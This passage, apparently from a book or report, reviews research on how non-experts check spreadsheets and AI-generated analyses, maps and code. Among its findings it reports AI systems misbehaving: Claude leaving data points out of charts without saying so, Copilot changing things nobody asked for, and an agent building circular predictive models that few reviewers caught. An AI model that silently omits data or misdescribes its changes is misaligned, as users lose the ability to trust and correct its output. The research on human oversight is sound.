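| Finding and fixing errors, 2002 | End users | Ready-made assertions | Found more errors, and found them faster |

The first result is the weakest evidence about non-experts because of who took part. *WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm* describes a study that tested the same question with end users. Another weakness is that the borders themselves show coverage, so people who had them may have covered more links simply by following the colours. The 2000 experiment gives better evidence because correct changes to a spreadsheet are useful whatever the borders show.

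Cook and colleagues add that in all the experiments, people with the aids had more appropriate confidence about whether their spreadsheets contained errors. This matters because most developers in Panko and Featherman's experiment were sure that their faulty spreadsheets were correct.

However, Cook and colleagues' summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Nearly all the group's participants were second- and third-year business students working on set exercises, and the tools' inventors ran the studies.

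### Surprise, explain, reward

The aid in the last of the four experiments was a set of assertions, which are conditions a value must satisfy. In Forms/3 an assertion is usually a range, such as "0 to 8" for the hours somebody worked on Monday. The system uses the ranges of a formula's inputs to calculate the range of its result. If each of five weekdays can have 0 to 8 hours, their total must lie between 0 and 40. If the formula accidentally adds Tuesday twice, the system calculates 0 to 48 instead. A user who has entered "0 to 40" for the total then sees a red circle around the two conflicting ranges.

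Both groups in that experiment had ticks and borders, so the experiment measured the benefit of the assertions alone. But computer scientists had written the assertions in advance. Even professional programmers are often unwilling to write them, and end users have less reason to, because they must do the work before knowing whether it will help.

Wilson and colleagues therefore designed a strategy called "surprise, explain, reward". When someone uses Help Me Test, the system displays the range of inputs it has tried as if it were an assertion. For Monday's hours, this might be "-1 to 0". The guesses are deliberately bad, because a user who knows that nobody works minus one hour may become curious about why the range is there. Pointing at the range brings up a short explanation that it is a guess, with a suggestion to correct it to protect against bad values. If the user changes it to "0 to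 8" while the cell still contains -1, a red circle immediately appears around the -1. Help Me Test also stays within the corrected range from then on.

None of this forces users to stop what they are doing. In a later experiment, the group compared this approach with messages that interrupted people immediately and found no reason to use the interruptions.

To test the strategy, Wilson and colleagues asked 16 business students to check two spreadsheets against their descriptions and fix any errors. The tutorial covered ticks and Help Me Test but never mentioned assertions. Fifteen students entered some anyway, and 14 did so in both tasks. In the first task, they took more than 13 minutes on average to enter one, and made 74% of their assertions by editing the system's guesses. By the second task, they had learned what assertions were for, so they took less than four minutes and made only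 33% of their assertions from guesses.

The students entered 279 assertions, and 95% of them were identical to ones the researchers had prepared. Users could evidently state a correct rule about a single value when the tool gave them a place to write it and an example to correct. Of the 54 red circles around conflicting assertions, 30 led to a corrected formula, as did 18 of the 39 around values outside their range. It is less clear whether the assertions made the spreadsheets more accurate, because the study had no comparison group and the students might have found some of these errors anyway. The students judged their own work fairly realistically, and their ratings of how correct the two spreadsheets were had correlations of 0.66 and 0.52 with actual correctness.

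### Where a blue border misleads

The system cannot check whether a ticked value is right. For *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (2005), Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel gave 20 students with no programming experience a gradebook and a payroll spreadsheet, each containing five errors that other end users had made. The students could tick values they judged right and put an X on those they judged wrong. In the gradebook, 9% of their ticks were on wrong values, and in the more difficult payroll spreadsheet, 21% were. Only 6% of their X-marks in the gradebook and 3% in the payroll spreadsheet were on right values.

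These are oracle mistakes, in which a person misjudges whether an output is right. A mistaken tick is worse than no tick, because it leaves the error in place and makes the border bluer. The payroll figure is especially worrying, since people need the most help with spreadsheets where they cannot easily tell what a value should be.

The group adapted its tools to these mistakes. When a user marks a value as wrong with an X, the system shades the cells that contributed to it, using darker shades for cells more likely to contain the error. Ticks lighten the shading, but it takes two to cancel one X, and in one version a cell that has contributed to a failure always keeps some shading. Ko and colleagues report that the feedback improved significantly when the system prevented large numbers of ticks from outweighing a few Xs. The shading helps users find an error only after someone has noticed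 a wrong value.

Even accurate ticks don't prove that a formula is correct. The treasurer ticked the Owed cell at 10 and 45 days, and its border turned blue. If the club's rule is that the charge applies from day 30, her formula is wrong for a member who is exactly 30 days late, but the border stays blue. Full coverage means she has tried every link at least once, but she would have to try every possible number of days to be sure the formula is correct.

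Missing logic is harder still to test. Suppose the club doesn't charge juniors for paying late, and the treasurer has forgotten this. Her formula doesn't refer to age, so the system has no link to colour red, and she can reach 100% coverage without testing a junior. The gradebook in Coblenz and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. When people added a column of marks that the existing average ignored, this created no new link to the average, so its border would presumably have stayed blue.

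Assertions can catch some omissions. If the user had left Tuesday out of the weekly hours, the system would have calculated a range of 0 to 32, which conflicts with the 0 to 40 she had entered. This works only because she stated the range independently of the formula. But someone who has forgotten the rule about juniors will probably leave it out of her assertions too.

### Why the method did not reach everyday spreadsheets

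Cook and colleagues called on spreadsheet makers to adopt some of these aids, but the ticks and coloured borders seem never to have become standard in Excel or its competitors. Excel's closest equivalent was data validation, which restricts what people can enter in a cell. In 2004 it did not carry these restrictions through formulas, display them automatically or update its warnings when something changed.

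The group tried to bring the method to Excel. Oregon State University's *Forms/3 Theses* lists a 2004 add-in that began as a student project, and another student later made the Excel version more stable. Carver, Fisher and Rothermel (2006) published *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel*.

Commercial spreadsheets were harder to handle than Forms/3. *Scaling up an end-user dependability framework for spreadsheets* lists features that the prototype lacked, including ranges, macros and libraries of mathematical functions. Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues acknowledge in *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* that the original method also did not scale well to large grids of copied formulas. If the treasurer copies her late-charge formula into eighty rows, the method requires at least two ticks per row, or 160 in total. The group extended the method to handle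 such grids in work published in 1999 and 2002.

Users may not have wanted the aids either. Ko and colleagues note that systematic testing takes time and end users usually see it as irrelevant to their work. Someone who believes her spreadsheet is right would have no reason to ask for coloured borders, and might resent seeing red ones whenever she wrote a formula.

Software companies also had little evidence of what such tools would achieve in an office. In a position paper on tools for locating spreadsheet errors, Shchekotykhin and Wotawa complain that researchers often evaluated these tools on artificial errors, and call for studies with users and in the field. The Oregon State experiments did involve users, but testing a few dozen students in a laboratory could not show a company how many costly mistakes its customers would avoid. Rothermel, Burnett and Li's patent on the method, *Methodology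 for testing spreadsheets*, may have been another obstacle. Google Patents lists it as expired.

### What the method needs from a program

The method relies on features that spreadsheets have and many other programs lack. Spreadsheets show the steps of a calculation in separate cells, so the user can judge them one at a time. If she saw only the final total, she could miss two errors that cancelled each other out. Spreadsheets also recalculate immediately, so she can try a new case quickly. Doing so is harmless, because the treasurer can type 45 without sending anyone a demand for £110.

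The system must also trace each value back to the formulas that produced it and show the result in terms the user understands. Fisher and colleagues made this easier by leaving out macros and other advanced features. Finally, the user has to know what each value should be.

The treasurer's AI-built web page gives her much less help with testing. It shows what each member owes but not how the program calculated it. Testing a case might change real records or send real emails, unless she has a separate copy to test on. Professional programmers have tools that record which parts of a program a test has run, but these usually report on lines of code, which she can't read. An AI system could build her a page that displays each step and propose cases to try, but somebody would still have to decide whether the answers were right.

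She can do that for the totals because she has her ledger, but no value on her own page depends on the rule about who may see whose debts. To give her something to tick for that rule, the program would have to show her what member 17 receives when he asks for member 18's balance.

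## Business professionals looking for errors in AI data analysis

The treasurer could check her totals against a ledger. A sales manager who asks an AI system which price would bring in the most money has no known answer to check the result against, so she can only judge whether the method makes sense. If she can't read the code, she has to judge the method from the plain-language explanation that AI systems usually supply with their results.

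In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well business professionals can find errors in AI data analysis. They recruited ten people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science. People in these jobs already use AI to analyse data. Of 26 professionals Virk and Liu asked, 18 said they did so with tools like ChatGPT every day or every week.

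### Eight analyses of television sales

Participants reviewed eight analyses of the same data, which covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at an imaginary television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, wrote and ran the code for each analysis and then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu had compared each explanation with the code and corrected it where necessary, so that it was complete, accurate and understandable to a layperson. All the errors were errors of approach. Virk and Liu excluded errors that exist only in the code, such as a call to a function with the wrong name, because nobody could find those from a description.

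Virk and Liu also tried to make sure participants were suspicious and worked hard. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, including any missing steps. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Few people who use AI at work have such strong reasons to look for mistakes.

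Every analysis had at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had identified. They called a flaw safety-critical if it would lead directly to a poor decision when nobody noticed it. They also recorded what kind of knowledge could reveal it. These are six of their examples:

| Request | Flaw in the analysis | Knowledge that could reveal it | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Gives its accuracy as a number that is hard to interpret | Technical or general | Yes |
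| Adjust whatever drives sales to maximise them | Adjusts competitors' online advertising too | Marketing | Yes |
| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical or general | Yes |
| Find what sustains growth over several weeks | Ignores the delay between marketing and sales | Technical | Yes |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing | No |
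| Show how discounts affect sales | Assumes that each further discount helps as much as the last | Technical or marketing | Yes |

### What the ten participants noticed

No flaw was noticed by all ten participants. Many were noticed by only one, and everybody missed some of the safety-critical ones. The participants found 79 flaws, or about one per person per analysis. Nearly three-quarters of the flaws involved technical content, so people without technical training can criticise a statistical method that somebody explains to them, but not reliably.

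The request for a model to predict sales shows why participants found the task difficult. The AI system compared two methods and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of 133,936,095, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Its square root is about 11,600, roughly how far a typical prediction was from the actual figure. Whether that is a large error depends on how large sales usually are, and the explanation didn't include that information. A reader could object that the number is uninformative without knowing any statistics, and one participant, a chief marketing officer, did complain that "we're just supposed to trust the results". But a marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies and thought it was productive to compare two models.

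According to the same explanation, the AI system used 80% of the data to build the models and 20% to test them. With 27 weeks of data, that left between five and six weeks for testing, which is very little. One participant did criticise the split, but wanted more data for testing than for building, which would have given the models even less to learn from.

Participants noticed mistaken statements more often than missing elements. One request was to add new variables that would help predict sales, but nobody named a variable that the AI system should have added. Most participants also didn't notice that the explanation of sales peaks left out holidays, although people in marketing presumably know more about holiday shopping than most programmers do. People who inspected spreadsheets had similar trouble noticing omissions.

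Virk and Liu were particularly puzzled that no participant pointed out one omission. When the AI system searched for ways to maximise sales, it kept advertising and the other drivers within their past ranges, which ruled out spending more on advertising than the company had before. Spending more is an obvious idea that requires no technical knowledge. Virk and Liu concluded that the participants' difficulty was in applying what they knew to an unfamiliar technical text.

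### Clearer steps and alternative methods

Virk and Liu had two ideas about why people missed so much. The AI system's decisions might have been hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or readers might have accepted each decision because they couldn't think of another. To test these ideas, they surveyed 18 more people who met the same criteria. Each person saw four explanations divided into separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, where the AI system had used mean squared error, one alternative was R-squared, the percentage of the variation in sales that a model explains.

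Showing the steps separately made a clear difference for only one flaw, in the pricing task. The AI system was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this. With separate steps, 8 of 9 did, probably because a single price stands out in a short list when the request mentions a range. With both separate steps and alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed. The alternatives were technical and may have distracted people from a simple fault.

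On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, but these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may make people think more critically in general, but they regard the evidence as preliminary. Only some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI system's choice, and neither their professional experience nor the time they spent explained the difference.

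The samples are too small to show whether alternatives help or hurt. If alternatives made no difference in the pricing task, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The improvement from 5 of 10 to 8 of 9 is no more certain. It also compares different people reading different AI responses, because Virk and Liu generated new ones for the second survey.

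*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), which used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, also found that clearer steps improved people's understanding more than their ability to find errors. Sixteen spreadsheet users tried an agent that paused after each step to explain its work and show the formulas, and one that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With the step-by-step agent, they could explain much more of what it had done and felt more in control. But the number of problems detected per session, including those the tool pointed out, rose only from 1.75 to 2.12, and the share of requirements that the spreadsheets met was about the same (53% and 50%). One participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Similarly, in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people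 preferred an agent whose plan they could review in advance, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different.

### How far the results apply

Virk and Liu's study was easier than real work in some ways and harder in others. Participants had accurate explanations, a warning and a reward. In ordinary use, the model that made the mistake also writes the explanation, and nobody corrects that explanation. People may not read it, either. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes a programming experiment in which participants largely ignored the summaries that the AI tool GitHub Copilot wrote of its changes.

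The participants knew nothing about the television company beyond what they were given. A marketing manager would know which weeks her own company ran a sale, and would care more about the answer. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work. The researchers also decided what counted as a flaw, and some of their examples are debatable. An analyst might defend a simple model of discounts as good enough for a first look.

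The study is still relevant to newer models because it measured whether people notice the flaws that are present, and better models don't make their users more observant. A newer model would probably account for holidays and try more than one price, so users would encounter fewer flaws. But the remaining flaws may be harder to notice, if the obvious ones disappear first.

A more serious gap is that no trained analysts took part. Without them, the study can't show whether participants missed flaws because they lacked training or because anybody would struggle to find flaws in a written account of someone else's analysis. Two studies from 2026 help answer this, although neither repeated Virk and Liu's tasks.

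### Trained people also miss errors

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, five of each. They had 30 minutes and a coding agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than the one in Virk and Liu's study. Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how they rated their own data science experience and skills. Four of the novices were software engineers, so they could read code but knew less about data analysis.

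The instructions told participants that the data did not record who had actually left, so they had to invent a stand-in for leaving. When Ma and colleagues tried the task beforehand, the agent did this in a circular way. For example, it might decide that people who work many evening hours and attend few meetings are likely to leave, and then have the model predict leaving from evening hours and meetings. The model would only reproduce the agent's rule. It could score above 90% for accuracy without having learned anything about who leaves, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

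Nine novices and six experts built a model. Seven of the novices' models and four of the experts' had this fault, and none of the 11 people who built them noticed. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Expertise therefore seems to help, but most of the experts who built a model still missed the fault. Experts who handed nearly everything to the agent sometimes understood as little as the novices did. Three of the study's eight experts scored zero when Ma and colleagues asked them about their own work.

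Time pressure probably made this worse. The participants who understood their work best completed only 30% of the task's requirements on average, compared with 76% for the others. Someone with several days might be able to finish the task and also understand the work.

Participants then reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without any AI help. The analysis asked whether use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was related to how people collaborate. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects:

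| Planted defect | People who noticed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Leaves out everyone who never used Copilot | 14 |
| Measures use in only one way | 12 |
| Compares organisations but not job levels | 12 |
| Uses an unsuitable chart for its main result | 8 |
| Draws a conclusion from an arbitrary cut-off | 5 |
| Scales a chart so that tiny differences look large | 3 |
| Describes steps that the code does not carry out | 0 |
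| Never states that it found no relationship | 0 |

These counts combine experts and novices, so they show which defects are hard for almost everyone but not how much expertise helped. People often noticed a questionable choice when the text stated it, but they rarely noticed a defect that required them to compare the text with the code or the numbers. The correlations in the analysis were about −0.005, or practically no relationship, but the text discussed only what a high or a negative correlation would mean, and nobody pointed this out. Nobody noticed that the code skipped a cleaning step the text described, either, although the group included data scientists and software engineers who could see the code. Virk and Liu had compared the text with the code themselves before their participants saw anything. A non-expert with an uncorrected explanation would have to trust that it matched the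 code.

Programmers have similar trouble even when the text is short and they have plenty of time. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result. About two-thirds were professional developers. The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected by chance. They were equally confident in both cases, and the more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

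In the hardest example, a function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned a single 1. The faulty assertion required 1 to appear twice, and only 10% of those who saw it realised it was wrong. To find the fault, people had to think of a list that contained the same number twice.

Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary language, but the comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were exactly right. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, against 63% with no comment, although this difference may be due to chance. They were also more confident than people who saw no comment. An incomplete explanation can therefore make people feel that they understand a program better without improving their judgment. Older models wrote the assertions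 and comments, but the researchers checked them and chose both good and bad ones, so the models' age hardly affects this result.

These results make it less likely that Virk and Liu's participants failed only because they weren't analysts. Training makes people more likely to recognise a fault like label leakage, but many trained people still miss it when the result looks finished and they have no independent answer to compare it with.

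### What people report about their own checking

Experiments of this kind are small because they take hours per person. Surveys can reach more people, but they measure something different. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no formal training or professional experience in programming, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals.

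Fawzy and colleagues found no significant differences in how far the three groups agreed with six statements about the quality of AI-generated code, including that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. Their habits differed more. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Some non-developers said they never check it, but no novices or professionals did. Non-developers were also more likely to say that they sometimes give up on fixing a program because they can't understand the code.

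Fawzy and colleagues suggest that people at every level know about the risks but differ in their ability to act on that knowledge. Practice may explain much of this difference. People who spent more time coding without AI reported more checking, and once the researchers controlled for this and other habits, the groups no longer differed significantly. Among the non-developers, 46% never coded without AI.

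None of this shows people's detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that they find. A professional who always checks might catch 90% of errors or 30%, and would give the same answer in a survey. People can report the errors they found but can't count those they missed, which is also why spreadsheet users overestimate their accuracy. Virk and Liu could estimate detection because they had themselves identified flaws in the analyses.

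People may also describe their habits inaccurately. Before their experiment, Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they are when they work with an AI agent. Novices rated themselves about one point higher on a five-point scale than observers later did, while the experts' average rating was close to the observers'. The comparison isn't exact, because participants described their usual work and the observers watched an unfamiliar task. People's answers can change even when the question is a simple one about experience. Fawzy and colleagues asked 96 people twice, four weeks apart, and 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

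People also mean different things by "checking". Like the professionals, the non-developers in the survey tended to agree that they test or review code carefully, but presumably few of them read it. Even trained people often rely on running the program. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who code with AI, 53% described running the code to see whether it worked, 19% described reading it and 3% described asking the AI to explain it. In interviews for *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 8 of 18 people who make data visualisations for a living said they look for visible errors, 5 said they check a few values and 2 said they look through the code. A circular model would probably pass most of these checks because it runs without errors and produces an impressive score.

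### Asking AI to find the errors

If people are poor at finding these errors, AI systems might find them instead. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people faulty database queries and written descriptions of what the queries should do. The participants ranged from beginners to people with more than six years' experience of SQL, the standard database query language. With help from ChatGPT, they finished 32 tasks and got 23 right (72%). When the researchers gave the tasks directly to GPT-5.4, one of the models the participants had used, it was right 90% to 100% of the time.

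One possible reason for the gap is that participants often gave the model too little information. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to a query, 33 included neither the description of what it should do nor any information about the database. Without the description, a model has to guess what the query is meant to do. Some participants left this information out deliberately because they wanted hints instead of a complete answer, while others may not have realised the model needed it.

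The sales and employee analyses are harder to check in this way because they have no single correct answer. Ma and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to help grade the participants' work, and gave it a detailed description of circular labels to look for. The human graders still had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on this item, where the model sometimes missed the leakage. They could do this because they knew data science and read the analyses themselves.

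Two of the novices also asked AI to check their work. One had several agents criticise one another, and the other, a senior designer, asked whether the prototype included every required output. Both analyses were complete, but both had a circular model that neither person noticed.

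## Making maps by prompt and with on-screen controls

A map should be easier to judge than a model that predicts which employees will leave, because people can see the result. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao, Lubin and Chasins asked 18 people to make interactive maps with on-screen controls, with prompts, and with both.

The controls belong to cartokit, a map-making tool the researchers built. A user picks colours, symbols and data columns from menus, and cartokit changes both the map and the JavaScript program that draws it. This is an example of direct manipulation, which means changing a program or its output with on-screen controls and seeing the effect at once. Spreadsheet users get similar feedback when they change a number.

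To make maps by prompt alone, participants used OpenAI's GPT-5 on GitHub Copilot's web page. They described the map in words, received a program and copied it to another website to run it. The remaining tool was a version of cartokit that also accepted prompts.

Connecting controls to code is an older idea. *Programmatic and Direct Manipulation, Together at Last* (2015), by Chugh, Hempel and colleagues, presented a system that changed the matching values in a program when a user changed a drawing on the screen. But Ziegler and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how people program this way.

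### How a prompt becomes a list of edits

Each time someone uses a control in cartokit, the tool produces a small structured edit, such as "shade this layer by that column". It applies the edit separately to the program and the map, and its developers proved that the two always match. The tool therefore doesn't have to rerun the whole program, and *Fast Direct Manipulation Programming with Patch-Reconciliation Correspondence* (2025) reports that the display responded almost three times as fast in tests.

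In the combined version, GPT-5 does not write JavaScript. It has to choose from the same set of edits that the controls produce. If a user asks for the Democratic vote share in each precinct in political colours, the model might return four edits:

- Turn the layer into a choropleth, a map that shades each area according to a number.
- Take that number from the column "pct_dem_lead", which holds the Democrats' lead.
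- Divide the values into equal intervals.
- Use a colour scheme from red to blue.

The menus then show the new settings, and the user can undo the edits step by step. Software also restricts what the model can return, so an edit can't name a nonexistent column or use an invalid colour code. A prompt therefore can't break the program or make the map disappear, but it can still produce a map of the wrong column.

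### Eighteen people and three published maps

Twelve participants were professional data journalists, and the others were students and researchers in fields such as geography. Half of the participants were JavaScript experts and half were near-novices. All but one of the near-novices had at most two years' experience with the language, and none had a full year with its mapping tools. Many of them were expert cartographers, so they resemble non-experts in other fields. But the groups reflected only JavaScript expertise, and one near-novice was studying computer science.

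Participants had 30 minutes with each tool to reproduce a map from The Washington Post, a different one each time. They received a picture of the map, the article it came from, the data and brief instructions. They then had ten minutes to make any map they liked from other data. The researchers varied the order of the tools.

| Tool | People who reproduced the map | Median time | Average workload, as rated by participants (0 to 20) |
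|---|---|---|---|
| cartokit with controls only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| cartokit with controls and prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Copilot with prompts only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

Six of the nine people who failed with Copilot gave up before their time ran out. The gap between Copilot and either version of cartokit is too large to be put down to chance. Adding prompts to cartokit's controls did not measurably speed people up, as the difference in time between the two versions could be due to chance.

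Programming experience made little difference with Copilot. Four of the nine near-novices and five of the nine experts finished, although four experts gave up on prompting at some point and edited the code by hand.

Three of the four successful near-novices had used cartokit earlier in the session, and the fourth was a professional cartographer. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that cartokit had taught them how to break a map into parts and what to call those parts. The count is weak evidence for this, because two-thirds of all participants used some version of cartokit before Copilot, so three out of four is about what we would expect if it had taught them nothing. The wording of the prompts is better evidence. After using cartokit, ten people divided their requests to Copilot much as cartokit's menus do, naming the type of map, then the data column, the colours and the way to group the values.

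### When people chose to prompt

In the combined tool, only 181 of the 2,946 edits (6.14%) came from prompts. Fourteen of the 18 people began with the controls, and four never prompted while reproducing their map. They said they already knew how to do what they wanted, so describing it in words would only add a step. The percentage may understate what prompts contributed, since trying six colours by hand counts as six edits.

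People mostly used prompts to avoid tedious work. One participant asked for colour-scale thresholds at every ten percentage points rather than setting them by hand, which took six to nine steps. Others styled one layer by hand, then asked the model to give a second layer the same style.

Prompts also helped when the controls were confusing. One near-novice wanted to colour power plants by energy source, but the menu listed only numerical columns because the layer was set up for numbers. The participant asked how to show the power source, and the model made the three necessary edits. But ten participants stopped prompting after the model failed or took too long, some after a single failure.

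These preferences may be specific to this group. All 18 had used mapping or graphics software with on-screen controls, while only 11 had programmed with an LLM. People who use chatbots every day and have never opened a mapping program might choose differently.

### How one prompt could undo earlier progress

With Copilot, a request to change one thing could change others. One expert had a working map of American power plants, with larger symbols for larger plants, and asked for colours to distinguish the categories. Copilot added the colours but also made all the symbols the same size.

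Another expert had two datasets on the map and asked Copilot to set the size and colour of the squares in one of them. The new program ran out of memory. The participant asked for something simpler, hoping to get back to a working map, and received a program that drew only the legend. "I felt like I had no control of what was going on," the participant said afterwards.

People who make charts for a living describe the same problem. One person interviewed for *Vibe Analysis* asked an LLM to shade certain states on a map, and it missed one. When asked to add that state, the LLM also shaded the Eastern seaboard. On the next attempt, it removed the seaboard but coloured in all the Canadian provinces. After many tries, the interviewee marked the states by hand with dots, which looked worse but was accurate.

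In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in charts use ChatGPT in 60 sessions. Of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart more readable, 11 failed, and one participant said that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". Lee and colleagues recommend controls that change one property and leave the rest alone, as cartokit's do.

In all these cases the person could see the damage, but a loss can also go unnoticed. O'Brien's *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program that recorded from a camera. The new version lacked the code that turned the camera on, and the researcher found out the next day, when there was no recording from the night.

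### What people missed when they looked at the map

With every tool, participants judged their programs mainly by looking at the map. This worked well for obvious faults. One expert asked the model to copy a style from one layer to another, saw that the two still differed and made the last three changes with the controls.

The menus sometimes showed what a prompt had changed more clearly than the map did. A near-novice asked for the data in increments of 0.25 and saw the map change, but could not tell how. The menu now read "Equal Interval", and the participant guessed that the model had responded to the word "increments" in the prompt.

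But one of the most experienced programmers in the study, a data journalist with 15 years of JavaScript, missed a serious error. The participant asked for a map shaded by "pct_dem_lead", but the model used "votes_total", which shows where many people voted, not whom they voted for. The map looked plausible, and the participant accepted it, although cartokit also displayed the setting and the code.

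A correct map can also look wrong. One near-novice mapped broadband access in American counties and was puzzled that all the symbols looked the same size. The program was short enough for this participant to read. It scaled the symbols evenly between the lowest and highest values, so they probably looked alike because most counties had values near the middle.

Copilot's programs were much harder to read. One ran to 403 lines and another to more than 600, partly because Copilot added features nobody had asked for. More than half the participants at some point received a program that displayed nothing. Experts could look for the cause, but near-novices could usually only report that the map was missing and ask again.

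Participants in Lee and colleagues' study rarely checked anything that looked fine. In 60 sessions, they tried three times to verify the data or the calculation, and many said they trusted the charts because they were clear. Two participants received charts of film budgets and revenues that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages for one person and yearly totals for the other.

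Both charts can be accurate. If a country makes 10 films one year at an average of $50 million, and 30 films some years later at an average of $30 million, the average has fallen by 40% while the total has risen from $500 million to $900 million. Someone who sees only one of the charts has no reason to suspect the other exists. With a menu showing "average" or "total", they would at least see that there was a choice.

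### A tool for maps against a tool for everything

The controls in cartokit cover a limited range of standard maps, which included the three newspaper maps. Copilot can write almost any program, but it had to build each map from scratch. Some participants asked the combined tool for more complicated analysis, such as calculations across several layers, which the controls could not do. The result of 18 against 9 therefore does not show that controls are better than prompts in general.

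Copilot's users also had to move the code to another website, and some copied only part of it and introduced errors of their own. A fairer test of prompting would have included a version of cartokit with prompts but no controls. Without it, the study can't show how much people gained from the controls and how much from the restriction to valid edits.

The task also gave participants a picture of the correct result, which people rarely have. The researchers kept a hidden list of features that each map needed, and when a participant claimed to be done but a feature was missing, they pointed it out and asked for it. The completion rates therefore measure whether people could make the map with that help, not how often they would have accepted a wrong one.

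### What newer agents change

Part of Copilot's poor result is already out of date. Before the study, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full written task as a prompt, but that was not enough to produce the maps. In July 2026 they gave the same descriptions to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, and it completed two of the three maps without help. The three maps took between 7 and 21 minutes, slower than most people using cartokit but faster than people using Copilot.

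An agent that checks its work visually needs a good view of the map, as a person does. On the third map, the agent had not set up its browser to draw the data properly, so its screenshots did not show the effects of its changes. It styled one layer wrongly and made an incorrect calculation in another. Ziegler recognised both faults from his knowledge of the data and corrected them with two more prompts.

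Ziegler and colleagues expect people using such an agent to finish about as often as people using cartokit. They are less confident that better models will help users understand what an agent has changed, or whether they want the change.

Lee and colleagues' results support that caution. They also gave the opening prompts from their 60 ChatGPT sessions to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT had produced four unusable charts from those prompts, and the other two systems produced none. But Claude often left out data points without mentioning it, and a tidy chart with missing data doesn't prompt the user to ask for another the way an unusable one does.

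Maps can also contain errors of this kind. In *A Dual-Helix Governance Approach Towards Reliable Agentic Artificial Intelligence for WebGIS Development* (2026), a model without special guidance mapped raw case counts when it should have mapped rates. If one district has 500 cases among 100,000 people and another has 50 among 5,000, a map of raw counts makes the first look ten times worse, although people in the second are twice as likely to be affected (1% against 0.5%), and the map has no visible defect. Agents given explicit mapping rules calculated the rates.

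Longer analyses leave more room for hidden mistakes. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tested six AI agents on 349 tasks based on questions that working map analysts had asked in an online forum. The best agent fully solved 32.7% of them. The agents usually called the mapping functions correctly, but they left steps out or did them in the wrong order. A finished map would often not show that a step was missing. The agents could use only a fixed set of 128 functions, so an agent free to write its own code might do better.

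Commercial products have also begun to combine controls with prompts. Replit's *Visual Editor*, part of a service for building web applications, lets users change text, colours and spacing directly, and passes more complicated changes to an AI agent. In cartokit, the controls always work after a prompt because the model can make only edits that the controls can handle. Ziegler and colleagues warn that if a model can rewrite the program freely, it may produce code that no control matches, and users would lose a way to inspect and correct its work. The rowing club's treasurer could use controls like Replit's to tidy up her members' page, but changing colours and spacing would not affect who can read whose balance.

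## Web applications built from plain-language requests

In early 2026, a social network called Moltbook attracted wide attention because its members were AI agents. Its founder wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said he had a vision of the technical architecture and AI made it real. He may therefore have known a good deal about software, but like the rowing club's treasurer, he ran a website whose code he had not written.

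Researchers at the security company Wiz examined the site on 31 January by browsing it as any visitor would. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes they could read and change everything in the site's database. The database held 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys to accounts at other companies. The researchers could edit any post on the site, which they confirmed by changing one.

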